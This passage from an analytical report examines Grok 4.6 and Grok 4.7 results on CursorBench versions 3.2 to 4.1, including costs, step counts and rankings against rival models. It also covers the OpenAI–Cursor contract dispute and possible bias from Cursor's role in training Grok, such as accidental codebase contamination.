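SpaceXAI doesn't explain the difference. An innocent explanation for CursorBench is that Cursor had published no score for Astra. SpaceXAI may have wanted one OpenAI model with a result in every row, which would explain the choice for the whole table. But readers still have no coding comparison with OpenAI's best model of the time.

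### Why Cursor's table has no GPT-6 model

Cursor has not published a reason. The likeliest one is a contract dispute that began shortly after SpaceX bought the company.

On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. It would keep existing models available until then but not provide future ones, and it named Astra as its upcoming model. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, citing a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

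Cursor's tables are consistent with this account. The 4.0 table includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which were already available to Cursor. Cursor published new results for GPT-5.6 Sol when it moved to version 4.1 in November, but the table still had no GPT-6 model on 1 December.

The contract may be only part of the explanation. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts. Cursor might have been able to test Astra the same way once OpenAI opened it to developers. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have allowed that or whether Cursor tried.

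SpaceXAI's price-performance claim is true of the models Cursor had tested, but those did not include Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. A single Astra setting that scored at least 46.3% at $6.01 or less would have taken Grok 4.7 at extra high effort off the frontier.

The dispute ended on 2 December, when OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. In the same week, SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, previously the name of SpaceXAI's own coding tool. Constantin reports that the renamed product now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. Cursor's team can therefore test them, but it now uses CursorBench 4.1, and scores on that version can't be compared directly with Grok 4.7's 46.3% on version 4.0.

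## How Grok 4.6 scored on the same tasks

Grok 4.6 briefly held first place on CursorBench in August 2026, when Cursor was still using version 3.2. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports a score of 69.9% at high effort, just below the 70.5% of Anthropic's Fable 5 at max effort. Nine days later, Musk posted a better result at extra high effort, a setting introduced with Grok 4.6, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*. The model scored 70.8% and cost $2.81 per task, compared with $17.32 for Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

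Grok 4.6's lead of 0.3 points over Fable 5 is too small to show that it was the better model, and Opus 5 at max was close behind with 70.0%. Grok 4.6 stood out more on cost, roughly matching both models for a sixth of Fable 5's cost and a third of Opus 5's.

On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4% at high effort and 41.4% at extra high.

### Why the scores fell by 29 points

Grok 4.6 didn't get worse at programming in the four weeks between its release and the first 4.0 results. Other models' scores also fell steeply, as Cursor's tables for the two versions show:

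| Configuration | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | 41.4% | 29.4 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 69.9% | 40.4% | 29.5 |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 64.9% | 41.3% | 23.6 |
| Sonnet 5, max | 61.5% | 34.1% | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 61.1% | 35.9% | 25.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 |

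Apart from Grok 4.6, 26 configurations appear in Cursor's tables for both version 3.2 and version 4.0, and all of them scored lower on 4.0, by 21.0 to 28.9 points. The change of benchmark version probably caused these drops. It is very unlikely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all damaged their models with updates within weeks of each other, though SpaceXAI could conceivably have done so with its own.

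A stricter grader could also have lowered every score, but Cursor lists only new problems in its changelog, and stricter grading wouldn't make the agents work longer. The tasks had become longer as well as harder, with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort going from an average of 48 steps per task to 99, and Opus 5 at max from 78 to 106.

Grok 4.6 also lost part of its cost advantage. Its average cost per task at extra high effort more than doubled, from $2.81 on version 3.2 to $6.10 on version 4.0, while Opus 5's at max effort rose by 45%. Opus 5 went from costing about three times as much as Grok 4.6 to costing twice as much.

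### What the lower rank suggests about long work

On 10 September, Grok 4.6 at extra high effort ranked 12th of the 43 configurations that LLMReference recorded for CursorBench 4.0. Part of its drop in rank from Cursor's summer table for version 3.2 came from new models, since six of the eleven configurations above it were settings of Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3, which were not in that table.

The other five are better evidence about Grok 4.6, because it had beaten all of them on version 3.2. Four were settings of Opus 5 and one was GPT-5.6 Sol at max. Opus 5 at medium effort went from 6.5 points behind Grok 4.6 at extra high on version 3.2 to 1.9 points ahead on 4.0.

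The gap on the new long-horizon problems alone is probably wider, since version 4.0 seems to have kept some older tasks. Suppose that three quarters of the 4.0 tasks are new, and that each model does as well on the remaining quarter as it did on version 3.2. For Opus 5 at max to reach its overall score, it would need 38.8% on the new tasks:

0.25 × 70.0 + 0.75 × 38.8 = 46.6

Grok 4.6 at extra high would need to score only 31.6% on the new tasks. The gap between the two would then be 7.2 points on those tasks, compared with 5.2 in the published table. The true share of new tasks is unknown, but under these assumptions it must be at least 57%, because GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort fell from 37.6% to 16.0%. With a smaller share, Luna would have scored above 16.0% even if it had failed every new task.

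These results suggest that Grok 4.6 was weaker on long tasks than its first place in August implied. SpaceXAI had promoted the model for such tasks, with "a particular focus on long-running agents".

Grok 4.6 may have stopped too early. At extra high effort it took 56 steps per task on CursorBench 4.0, while Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 took between 99 and 128 at their top settings. But a low step count isn't necessarily a fault, since Fable 5.1 at low effort took only 51 steps and scored 3.7 points higher than Grok 4.6.

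Other explanations are possible. The new tasks also test skills such as following a design, and Grok 4.6 may be bad at those regardless of task length. Familiarity with the older tasks could also have raised its score on version 3.2, because its predecessor was accidentally trained on a copy of Cursor's code. Cursor says it removed that data for later models, though. Grok 4.6's fall is also less unusual as a share of its original score. It kept 58%, while Sonnet 5 kept 55% and Composer 2.5 kept 49%. The comparison with Opus 5 is the most informative because the two models had similar scores on version 3.2.

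### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 at equal effort

SpaceXAI's launch table for Grok 4.7 sets the new model at extra high effort beside Grok 4.6 at high effort, which makes the improvement look like 5.9 points. With both models at extra high, it is 4.9 points. These are Cursor's 4.0 results for all four levels:

| Effort level | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Difference in score | Steps (4.7 and 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
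| Low | 33.1% at $1.58 | 33.4% at $2.25 | −0.3 | 40 and 32 |
| Medium | 41.6% at $3.49 | 36.1% at $3.48 | +5.5 | 60 and 40 |
| High | 43.9% at $4.69 | 40.4% at $5.20 | +3.5 | 71 and 48 |
| Extra high | 46.3% at $6.01 | 41.4% at $6.10 | +4.9 | 88 and 56 |

SpaceXAI labelled both effort levels, so the launch table isn't false, but one point of its 5.9-point gap comes from the difference in effort. The company may have kept using the level from its August announcement, which is also Grok 4.6's default. But it could have used the right figure, 41.4%, which Cursor had published at least eleven days before Grok 4.7 came out.

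The corrected comparison still favors Grok 4.7. At extra high effort, it scored 4.9 points higher than Grok 4.6 and cost 9 cents less per task. At medium effort, it scored about the same as Grok 4.6 did at extra high, for $2.61 less. Low effort was the only setting where the score didn't improve.

Grok 4.7 does more work than Grok 4.6 at the same effort setting. At extra high, Grok 4.7 took 88 steps and Grok 4.6 took 56. The two models scored almost the same when they took a similar number of steps. Grok 4.7 scored 41.6% in 60 steps at medium effort, and Grok 4.6 scored 41.4% in 56 steps at extra high. Much of Grok 4.7's improvement therefore seems to come from working longer, which fits SpaceXAI's decision to train it on problems lasting many hours.

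Grok 4.6 might not have caught up with Grok 4.7 by working longer. Raising its effort from high to extra high added eight steps but only one point on CursorBench 4.0. Grok 4.7 gained 13.2 points between low and extra high effort, compared with 8.0 for Grok 4.6, and this ability to use extra steps productively is itself an improvement.

### The same comparison on CursorBench 4.1

Cursor retested both models on CursorBench 4.1, which has modified instruction-following problems and a longer time limit. Grok 4.7 still scored higher than Grok 4.6 at the three highest effort levels, but it now cost more at all four.

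| Effort level | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Difference in score | Extra cost of Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.5% at $2.73 | 33.1% at $1.76 | −1.6 | $0.97 |
| Medium | 42.5% at $5.52 | 38.9% at $2.59 | +3.6 | $2.93 |
| High | 46.0% at $6.88 | 41.3% at $4.28 | +4.7 | $2.60 |
| Extra high | 48.6% at $10.19 | 44.3% at $5.26 | +4.3 | $4.93 |

At low effort, Grok 4.7 scored 1.6 points lower than Grok 4.6 and cost 55% more. The difference in score could easily be chance, but neither version of the benchmark shows any gain at this effort level. A developer who wants quick, cheap answers has no reason to switch based on these results, unless Grok 4.7's lower cost on CursorBench 4.0 is a better guide to what they would pay.

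Grok 4.6 at extra high effort also beat Grok 4.7 at medium effort, 44.3% to 42.5%, and cost 26 cents less per task. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 had scored higher and cost less in the same comparison. The score difference is small in both versions, so the change in cost matters more.

On the 4.1 figures, a developer who switches from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, both at extra high effort, gains 4.3 points and pays $4.93 more per task, or about $115 for each additional task solved. On the 4.0 figures, the same switch adds 4.9 points and costs a few cents less per task.

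The evidence for an improvement in score is stronger than the evidence for an improvement in value. Grok 4.7 led by 3.5 to 5.5 points at medium, high and extra high effort on both versions. A lead of that size on a single test might be luck. The two versions probably share most of their tasks, so they aren't independent tests, but the repeated result makes it less likely that a few lucky attempts produced the lead.

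### How a task can cost more at unchanged token prices

SpaceXAI's *Pricing* lists the same token rates for both models, including for cached input, but on 4.1 Grok 4.7's average task cost 55% to 113% more than Grok 4.6's. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the agent uses, how much of its input is billed at the cached rate, and how long its conversation becomes.

Most of the difference in cost at high and extra high effort comes from the number of steps. Grok 4.7 at extra high took 110 steps on 4.1, 77% more than Grok 4.6's 62, and cost 94% more.

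SpaceXAI also charges more for long conversations, doubling the rates for every token in a request once the text sent to either model reaches 200,000 tokens. Reading 199,000 cached tokens costs about 10 cents, but reading 201,000 costs about 20 cents.

In the earlier example of the late reports, the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 at each step. If the harness never shortens the conversation, it passes the threshold at step 65. A job of 60 steps would cost $3.42. A job of 80 steps would cost more than twice as much, $7.67, of which $1.92 is the surcharge.

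Caching can change the cost even when the number of steps stays the same. Reading 60,000 input tokens costs 3.5 cents if 95% of them get the cached price, but 5.7 cents if only 70% do. A harness can lose the discount by changing something near the start of the conversation, because a provider can usually reuse stored text only up to the first difference.

The longer time limit in CursorBench 4.1 probably isn't the main reason Grok 4.7 became more expensive. At low effort, its cost rose from $1.58 on 4.0 to $2.73 on 4.1, though it took about as many steps (40 and 42) and used slightly fewer tokens. Cursor's token column probably counts only output. If so, output accounts for just 9 cents of the $2.73, and almost all of the increase must have come from input.

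Grok 4.6's cost fell at every effort level, by between 14% and 26%, even though it took at least as many steps as before. At extra high effort, its average cost per step fell from 10.9 cents to 8.5, while Grok 4.7's rose from 6.8 cents to 9.3. Changes to Cursor's harness or to how well caching worked for each model could produce this pattern, but Cursor hasn't explained it. Until it does, the published costs aren't enough to tell which model is cheaper to run.

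## Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1 and against later models

On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% at extra high effort, up from 46.3% on version 4.0. Its average cost per task rose from $6.01 to $10.19. It also took more steps per task, up from 88 to 110, and used more tokens, up from 70,141 to 90,268.

Cursor gives no date for version 4.1, but it must have appeared between 16 and 23 November 2026. LLMReference was still copying 4.0 results from Cursor's page on 16 November, and on 23 November it described 4.0 as no longer the current release.

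Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 by 5.5 points when both are scored on the same version of the test, but the gap looks like 3.2 points on Cursor's page for Grok 4.7. The page gives Grok 4.7's new score of 48.6% above the old launch table, where the rivals' scores, including Fable 5.1's 51.8%, still come from version 4.0.

### What the longer time limit was worth

Cursor both lengthened the time limit and modified the instruction-following problems, and it published no result with only one of these changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to Grok 4.7's extra 2.3 points. The longer limit may have helped, since the model is slow and thorough at extra high effort.

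Other models' scores help separate the effect of the longer limit from that of the modified problems. Most agents at low effort stop early, so a longer limit should do little for them, and changes in their scores mostly reflect the modified problems. The table shows the change in score from 4.0 to 4.1 for the 11 models with results on both versions.

| Model | Change at low effort | Change at highest effort tested |
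|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| **Grok 4.7** | **−1.6** | **+2.3** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | −3.6 | +1.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | −4.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | −4.0 | +3.6 |

Ten of the 11 models lost points at low effort, and all 11 did better at their highest effort than at low. The simplest explanation is that the modified problems are harder and that the extra time made up for this where agents work longest. If so, the longer limit raised Grok 4.7's score by more than 2.3 points, perhaps by about four, which is the 2.3 it gained plus the 1.6 it lost to the harder problems. This assumes that those problems lowered its score equally at both effort levels, which only Cursor can check.

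The extra time doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 at max effort took fewer steps on 4.1 (144) than on 4.0 (185). Cursor may have changed its harness between the two versions. A 2.3-point change could also be chance if the benchmark has only a few hundred tasks.

The extra steps explain only part of the higher cost. Taking 25% more steps means reading about 56% more text, which could account for roughly $3 of the $4.18 increase. The cause of the rest is unknown, and so is the cause of the increase at low effort, where Grok 4.7 took almost no extra steps.

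### Eighth of twelve models

Grok 4.7 at extra high effort ranks 22nd of the 53 configurations in Cursor's 1 December table. If only each model's best configuration is counted, Grok 4.7 ranks eighth of twelve models.

| Rank | Model and best setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, extra high | 61.4% | $8.09 |
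| 4 | Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| 5 | Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Argon, high | 56.5% | $9.14 |
| 7 | Sonnet 5.5, max | 54.4% | $8.63 |
| **8** | **Grok 4.7, extra high** | **48.6%** | **$10.19** |
| 9 | Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| 10 | Grok 4.6, extra high | 44.3% | $5.26 |
| 11 | Muse Spark 1.3, max | 41.9% | $2.89 |
| 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

All seven models above Grok 4.7 are newer. Four are Google's Gemini models and three are from Anthropic. Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November, eight weeks after Grok 4.7, and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google promotes the model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

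Neon's lead over Anthropic's models may be smaller than it looks on CursorBench 4.1. With both models at extra high effort, Neon beats Fable 5.2 by 6.6 points on that test. On the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Neon scores 59 and Fable 5.2 scores 58. The two tests use different tasks and harnesses. Neon is cheaper on both.

Grok 4.7 ranks 22nd on CursorBench 4.1 and was 20th of 81 configurations on 4.0 on 8 November. These ranks aren't comparable because Cursor's 4.1 table leaves out several models that had beaten it on 4.0, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Wonder. Among configurations with results on both versions, Grok 4.7 at extra high moved up four places, but two of the four it passed, Haiku 5.5 at max and Gemini 4 Argon at low, are less than a point behind it.

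SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have released a successor to Grok 4.7. Cursor's table lists no newer Grok, and as of 3 December there was none among the 80 highest-scoring models on SvelteBench, a leaderboard for code written with the Svelte web framework. Those 80 do include Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Off the price-performance frontier

Grok 4.7 at extra high effort was on the price-performance frontier of the models that Cursor had tested by September. On CursorBench 4.1 it is far from the frontier, because 16 configurations score higher and cost less. Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort scores 57.7% for $3.07, which is 9.1 points more than Grok 4.7 at less than a third of the cost. Fable 5.2 at low effort scores 53.4% for $4.26. Opus 5.5 at medium effort scores 50.0% for $2.85, though its 1.4-point lead could be due to chance.

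Grok 4.7 would be off the frontier even without the unexplained rise in its cost. At its old cost of $6.01 per task, seven configurations would still beat it on both score and cost. To return to the frontier with the same score, it would have to cost less than $2.85 per task, 72% below its current cost.

Its other settings are off the frontier too. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scores 45.2% for $0.56 at extra high effort, while Grok 4.7 scores 42.5% for $5.52 at medium effort. The nine configurations now on the frontier are all five settings of Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 at medium, and Gemini 4 Neon at medium, high and extra high.

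These comparisons use list prices, which matter most to developers who pay by the token. Cursor's subscriptions include a significant amount of Grok 4.7 usage, so a subscriber may pay nothing extra for a task that costs $10.19 at list price.

Results are similar on *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which competes with Cursor and makes the coding agent Devin. It grades whether an agent's changes are good enough to merge into a real project. Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On version 1.1, Grok 4.7 trailed Opus 5.5 by only 7.0 points. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average, so Grok 4.7 may fall further behind as tasks get larger, although the grading also became stricter.

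Cognition puts Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of its own price-performance frontier and Luna, Haiku and Sol models at the cheap end. It doesn't name Grok 4.7 as part of the frontier. Its results include newer OpenAI models that Cursor's table lacks, and its ranking differs from Cursor's. Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3 points below Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 2.0 but 7.9 points above it on CursorBench 4.1.

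### When Grok 4.7 was first overtaken

Later models had already displaced Grok 4.7 from the frontier on version 4.0. In Cursor's table of 8 November, 12 configurations of six models matched or beat its 46.3% for less than $6.01: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

It probably happened at least a month earlier. LLMReference recorded Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 5 October, but only at max effort, where they scored higher than Grok 4.7 but were too expensive to displace it, at $13.43 and $9.67 per task. But LLMReference says it picked the highest-scoring setting Cursor published for each model, which implies that cheaper settings were already in the table. One of them was probably Opus 5.5 at high effort, which beat Grok 4.7 on both score and cost.

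The earliest plausible date is 22 September, the day after Grok 4.7's release. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists CursorBench 4.0 among the launch results for Opus 5.5, so someone had tested at least one Opus 5.5 setting by then. If Cursor published results for the cheaper settings that day, Grok 4.7 was on the frontier for about 24 hours.

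### Why Opus 5.5 costs less to run

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, at least double Grok 4.7's rates. It still costs less per task at most effort levels, partly because Anthropic cut its price for cached input. Franzen reports that reading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens with Opus 5.5, compared with $0.50 with Opus 5 and Grok 4.7.

The earlier example of the late reports shows the effect. Suppose both models take the same number of steps and Anthropic bills new input to Opus 5.5 at $5 per million tokens, its rate for storing text in the cache.

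| Steps | Grok 4.7 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.32 |
| 34 | $1.28 | $1.27 |
| 50 | $2.47 | $2.09 |

Opus 5.5 costs more than Grok 4.7 on short jobs but becomes cheaper at about 34 steps, because most of the bill on a long job is for rereading old text. SpaceXAI's low headline prices therefore help least on long jobs, which is the use it promotes Grok 4.7 for.

On CursorBench 4.1, Opus 5.5 at high effort also took fewer steps than Grok 4.7 at extra high effort (64 against 110) and scored 5.9 points more. Anthropic advertises Opus 5.5 as 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. On CursorBench 4.0, it was 39% cheaper at extra high effort and 56% cheaper at high effort, but 12% more expensive at max effort.

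### Cost per solved task

Grok 4.7 at extra high effort costs $20.97 per solved task on CursorBench 4.1, again calculated by dividing cost by score, up from $12.98 on version 4.0. Of the 53 configurations on 4.1, only Fable 5.2 at extra high and at max effort costs more per solved task. Haiku 5.5 at max effort has almost the same score as Grok 4.7 but costs $2.36 per solved task, about a ninth as much.

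This measure treats a failed attempt as costing nothing beyond its tokens. In practice somebody has to check the result, and checking takes time whether or not the agent succeeded. If each check costs *c* dollars, the cost of a solved task becomes

(cost per task + *c*) / score

The last column below assumes that a check costs $20, perhaps a quarter of an hour of a programmer's time.

| Configuration | Score | Cost per solved task | With a $20 check |
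|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $2.36 | $43.68 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $5.32 | $39.98 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 50.0% | $5.70 | $45.70 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 53.4% | $7.98 | $45.43 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $16.31 | $46.90 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $20.97 | $62.12 |

When the cost of checking is included, Grok 4.7 costs 42% more per solved task than Haiku 5.5, rather than nine times as much. Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort becomes the cheapest of all 53 configurations because its higher score means fewer checks are spent on failed attempts. Grok 4.7 is still the most expensive in the table above.

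Cost per solved task also makes weak agents look too good. Haiku 5.5 at low effort has one of the lowest figures, about 29 cents, but it fails 72% of the tasks. A buyer can't expect to solve the rest for 29 cents each, because a model that fails a hard task will often fail it again. The tasks a cheap agent solves may also be the easier ones, but Cursor doesn't publish which tasks each model solved.

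The score also may not be the share of tasks solved. If Cursor's grader gives partial credit, an agent could score 48.6% while completely solving less than 48.6% of the tasks. Partial credit would change the dollar figures for every model, but it is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference between two models with nearly equal scores.

For someone already using Grok 4.7, the cost of going up one effort level is more useful than the average. Moving from high to extra high effort on CursorBench 4.1 adds 2.6 points and $3.31 per task, or about $127 for each additional task solved, compared with about $55 on 4.0. Switching from Grok 4.7 at high effort to Gemini 4 Neon at medium would save $3.81 per task and add 11.7 points.

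## Cursor's part in training Grok and what it means for the scores

Cursor says it trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, and it then tested the model on its own benchmark. Both companies now belong to SpaceX, which benefits from a high score.

This doesn't show that the 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 is wrong. But even a small bias would matter, because Grok 4.7's place on the price-performance frontier depended on a 1.2-point lead over a cheaper setting of Fable 5.1.

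### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or pay $10 billion to work with it instead, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In June, a week after its shares began trading, SpaceX told regulators it would go ahead with the purchase. The deal took effect on 14 August.

Cursor also says its partnership with SpaceXAI on model training began in April. It therefore had a large financial interest in Grok months before the sale closed. Cursor was still a separate company when it published results for Grok 4.5 in July, but it was a SpaceX subsidiary when it published all its results for Grok 4.7.

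Cursor also has reasons to report scores accurately. It sells access to Claude and other companies' models alongside Grok, and customers who choose a model based on a misleading table will probably be unhappy with Cursor.

### The Cursor code in Grok 4.5's training data

Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July without a CursorBench score. Cursor explained in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor said it had removed the copy for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, also omits CursorBench from its eleven coding tests.

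Cursor later added Grok 4.5 to its CursorBench 3.2 table and marked all three of the model's rows with an asterisk. At high effort, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, level with Opus 5 at high effort, and cost $1.51 per task compared with $3.91 for Opus 5. In the note under the table, Cursor writes that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was unintentionally included in training" and that the "exact score impact is unclear".

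The reference answer to a task is code that a Cursor engineer committed. A model trained on the codebase may be able to locate a bug without searching. If the copy of the codebase used in training dates from after the engineer's fix, the model may have been trained on the answer too. Cursor hasn't said how old the copy was.

Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter review of Grok 4.5, concludes that the model had memorized the answers in training. That goes further than Cursor's disclosure, which establishes only that the model saw the codebase. The review also credits Cursor for disclosing the problem, which is fair because outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

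### Whether Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 inherited the problem

Cursor put no asterisk on the rows for Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7. The omission is probably right for Grok 4.7 but doubtful for Grok 4.6.

Deleting a file from a training set doesn't erase what an existing model has learned from it. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), SpaceXAI's disclosure for the European market, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, developed from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of that model. If the checkpoint had already learned from Cursor's code, Grok 4.6 began with the same knowledge. The extra training may have weakened that knowledge without removing it.

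SpaceXAI could have avoided this by starting from a checkpoint saved before the code entered training, but the code isn't mentioned in the training summary or in the training and CursorBench sections of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI also compares Grok 4.6's CursorBench score with Grok 4.5's 66.7% without including Cursor's warning about that figure.

Grok 4.6 at high effort scored 3.2 points higher than Grok 4.5 on CursorBench 3.2, and 2.5 to 11.9 points higher on the five other coding tests in its model card. If Grok 4.5 had a large advantage on CursorBench and Grok 4.6 had lost it, the gain there would probably have been unusually small, or even a loss. Either the advantage was small or Grok 4.6 kept much of it, and the scores don't show which.

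Grok 4.7 has a new base model, which never learned from the code if Cursor really did remove it. A trace of the code could still have reached Grok 4.7 indirectly, because SpaceXAI fine-tuned Grok 4.6 partly on examples generated by Grok 4.5 models and may have fine-tuned Grok 4.7 on examples generated by Grok 4.6. This would pass on much less than building directly on the old model.

If Grok 4.6 kept some of the advantage and Grok 4.7 didn't, the 4.9-point gap between them on CursorBench 4.0 understates the real improvement. Grok 4.6's first place in August would also be in doubt, because its lead was only 0.3 points.

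### Training data that resembles the tasks

Even without the copied code, Grok's training probably resembles CursorBench more than its rivals' training does. According to Cursor, Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and agents work on codebases. SpaceXAI then trained Grok 4.6 further on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". The companies also trained Grok 4.7 together, so its training probably included similar data.

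This training benefits people who use Grok 4.7 in Cursor, so it is fair for CursorBench to reward it. The benefit may be smaller in other companies' tools, which would make the score a weaker guide to the model's performance there.

A more serious possibility is that the same session ends up in both the training data and the benchmark. Cursor's engineers use their own product, and anonymizing a session may not remove the code or the fix. In its training summary for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI mentions filters for quality, safety and personal information, but none for benchmark tasks. Cursor has an obvious reason to keep the two apart and may well do so. There is no evidence of overlap, but the accident with Grok 4.5 shows that Cursor's own code could get into the training data.

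### A harness that Grok knows

A model can also do better when it is tested in software it trained with. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5, an earlier model of its own, in a simulated harness with the same tools as its real one.

The evidence for Grok is less direct. Cursor's description of Grok 4.7's training names only one harness, Grok Bot, although the recorded Cursor sessions would have exposed earlier Grok models to Cursor's tools. The analyst firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that SpaceX can now optimize Grok and Cursor's harness as one system, but this doesn't show that SpaceX has done so.

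Better evidence that Grok 4.5 was sensitive to its harness comes from its model card, where SpaceXAI reports results on two versions of DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. The testers ran each model in its own maker's harness for version 1.0, but used mini-swe-agent, a harness that doesn't belong to any of the four makers, for version 1.1.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, maker's harness | DeepSWE 1.1, shared harness | Change in points |
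|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% | +2.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% | −9.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% | +3.2 |

Grok 4.5 lost nine points while the other three gained. Version 1.1 also updated the benchmark, so the harness may not explain all of this, though a change in the tasks that hurt only Grok would be odd. The result concerns SpaceXAI's harness rather than Cursor's, and Grok 4.7 may be less sensitive to the harness.

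Cursor's harness can also help rivals' models. Endor Labs, a software security company, first tested Fable 5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, where it scored 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for security. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that the model did better in Cursor, where it solved five security tasks that no other combination of model and agent had solved.

Cursor also credited its prompt and harness improvements with part of Fable 5.2's score, so this work doesn't benefit only Grok. It could still benefit Grok more than other models, and running every model in both the old and new harnesses would show whether it does.

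### The choice of tasks

A benchmark's owner also decides what it tests. CursorBench 4.0 added long-horizon problems at about the time Cursor was helping to train Grok 4.7 on jobs lasting many hours. An owner that knows what its next model is good at can easily come to see that skill as the most important, without intending to cheat.

The timing of the new tasks looks more suspicious than the rest of the evidence. Cursor had announced a larger update in July, partly because of the Grok 4.5 accident, and developers were already giving agents longer jobs. Cursor could have favored Grok more easily by keeping the old tasks, on which Grok 4.6, the Grok model on sale at the time, ranked first. It fell to 12th on the new ones.

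It remains possible that the new tasks suited Grok 4.7 in particular, which readers can't check from a single overall score.

### How Grok 4.6 did on other companies' tests

If Cursor's benchmark favours Grok, Grok should do better on it than on other coding tests. Grok 4.6 fits that pattern. Its model card covers six coding tests, and CursorBench is the only one run by a company that helped train the model. The table compares Grok 4.6 at high effort with Opus 5 at max.

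| Benchmark | Who ran it | Grok 4.6 | Opus 5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | 69.9% | 70.0% | −0.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 61.3% | 63.6% | −2.3 |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | 56.4% | 63.7% | −7.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | 65.9% | 74.0% | −8.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | 26.0% | 43.5% | −17.5 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Abundant AI | 31.9% | 50.0% | −18.1 |

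The pattern is the same against Fable 5, which Grok 4.6 trailed by 0.6 points on CursorBench and by 2.4 to 13.1 on the other tests. It is weaker against GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok 4.6 led by 2.7 points on CursorBench but by 10.6 on APEX-SWE.

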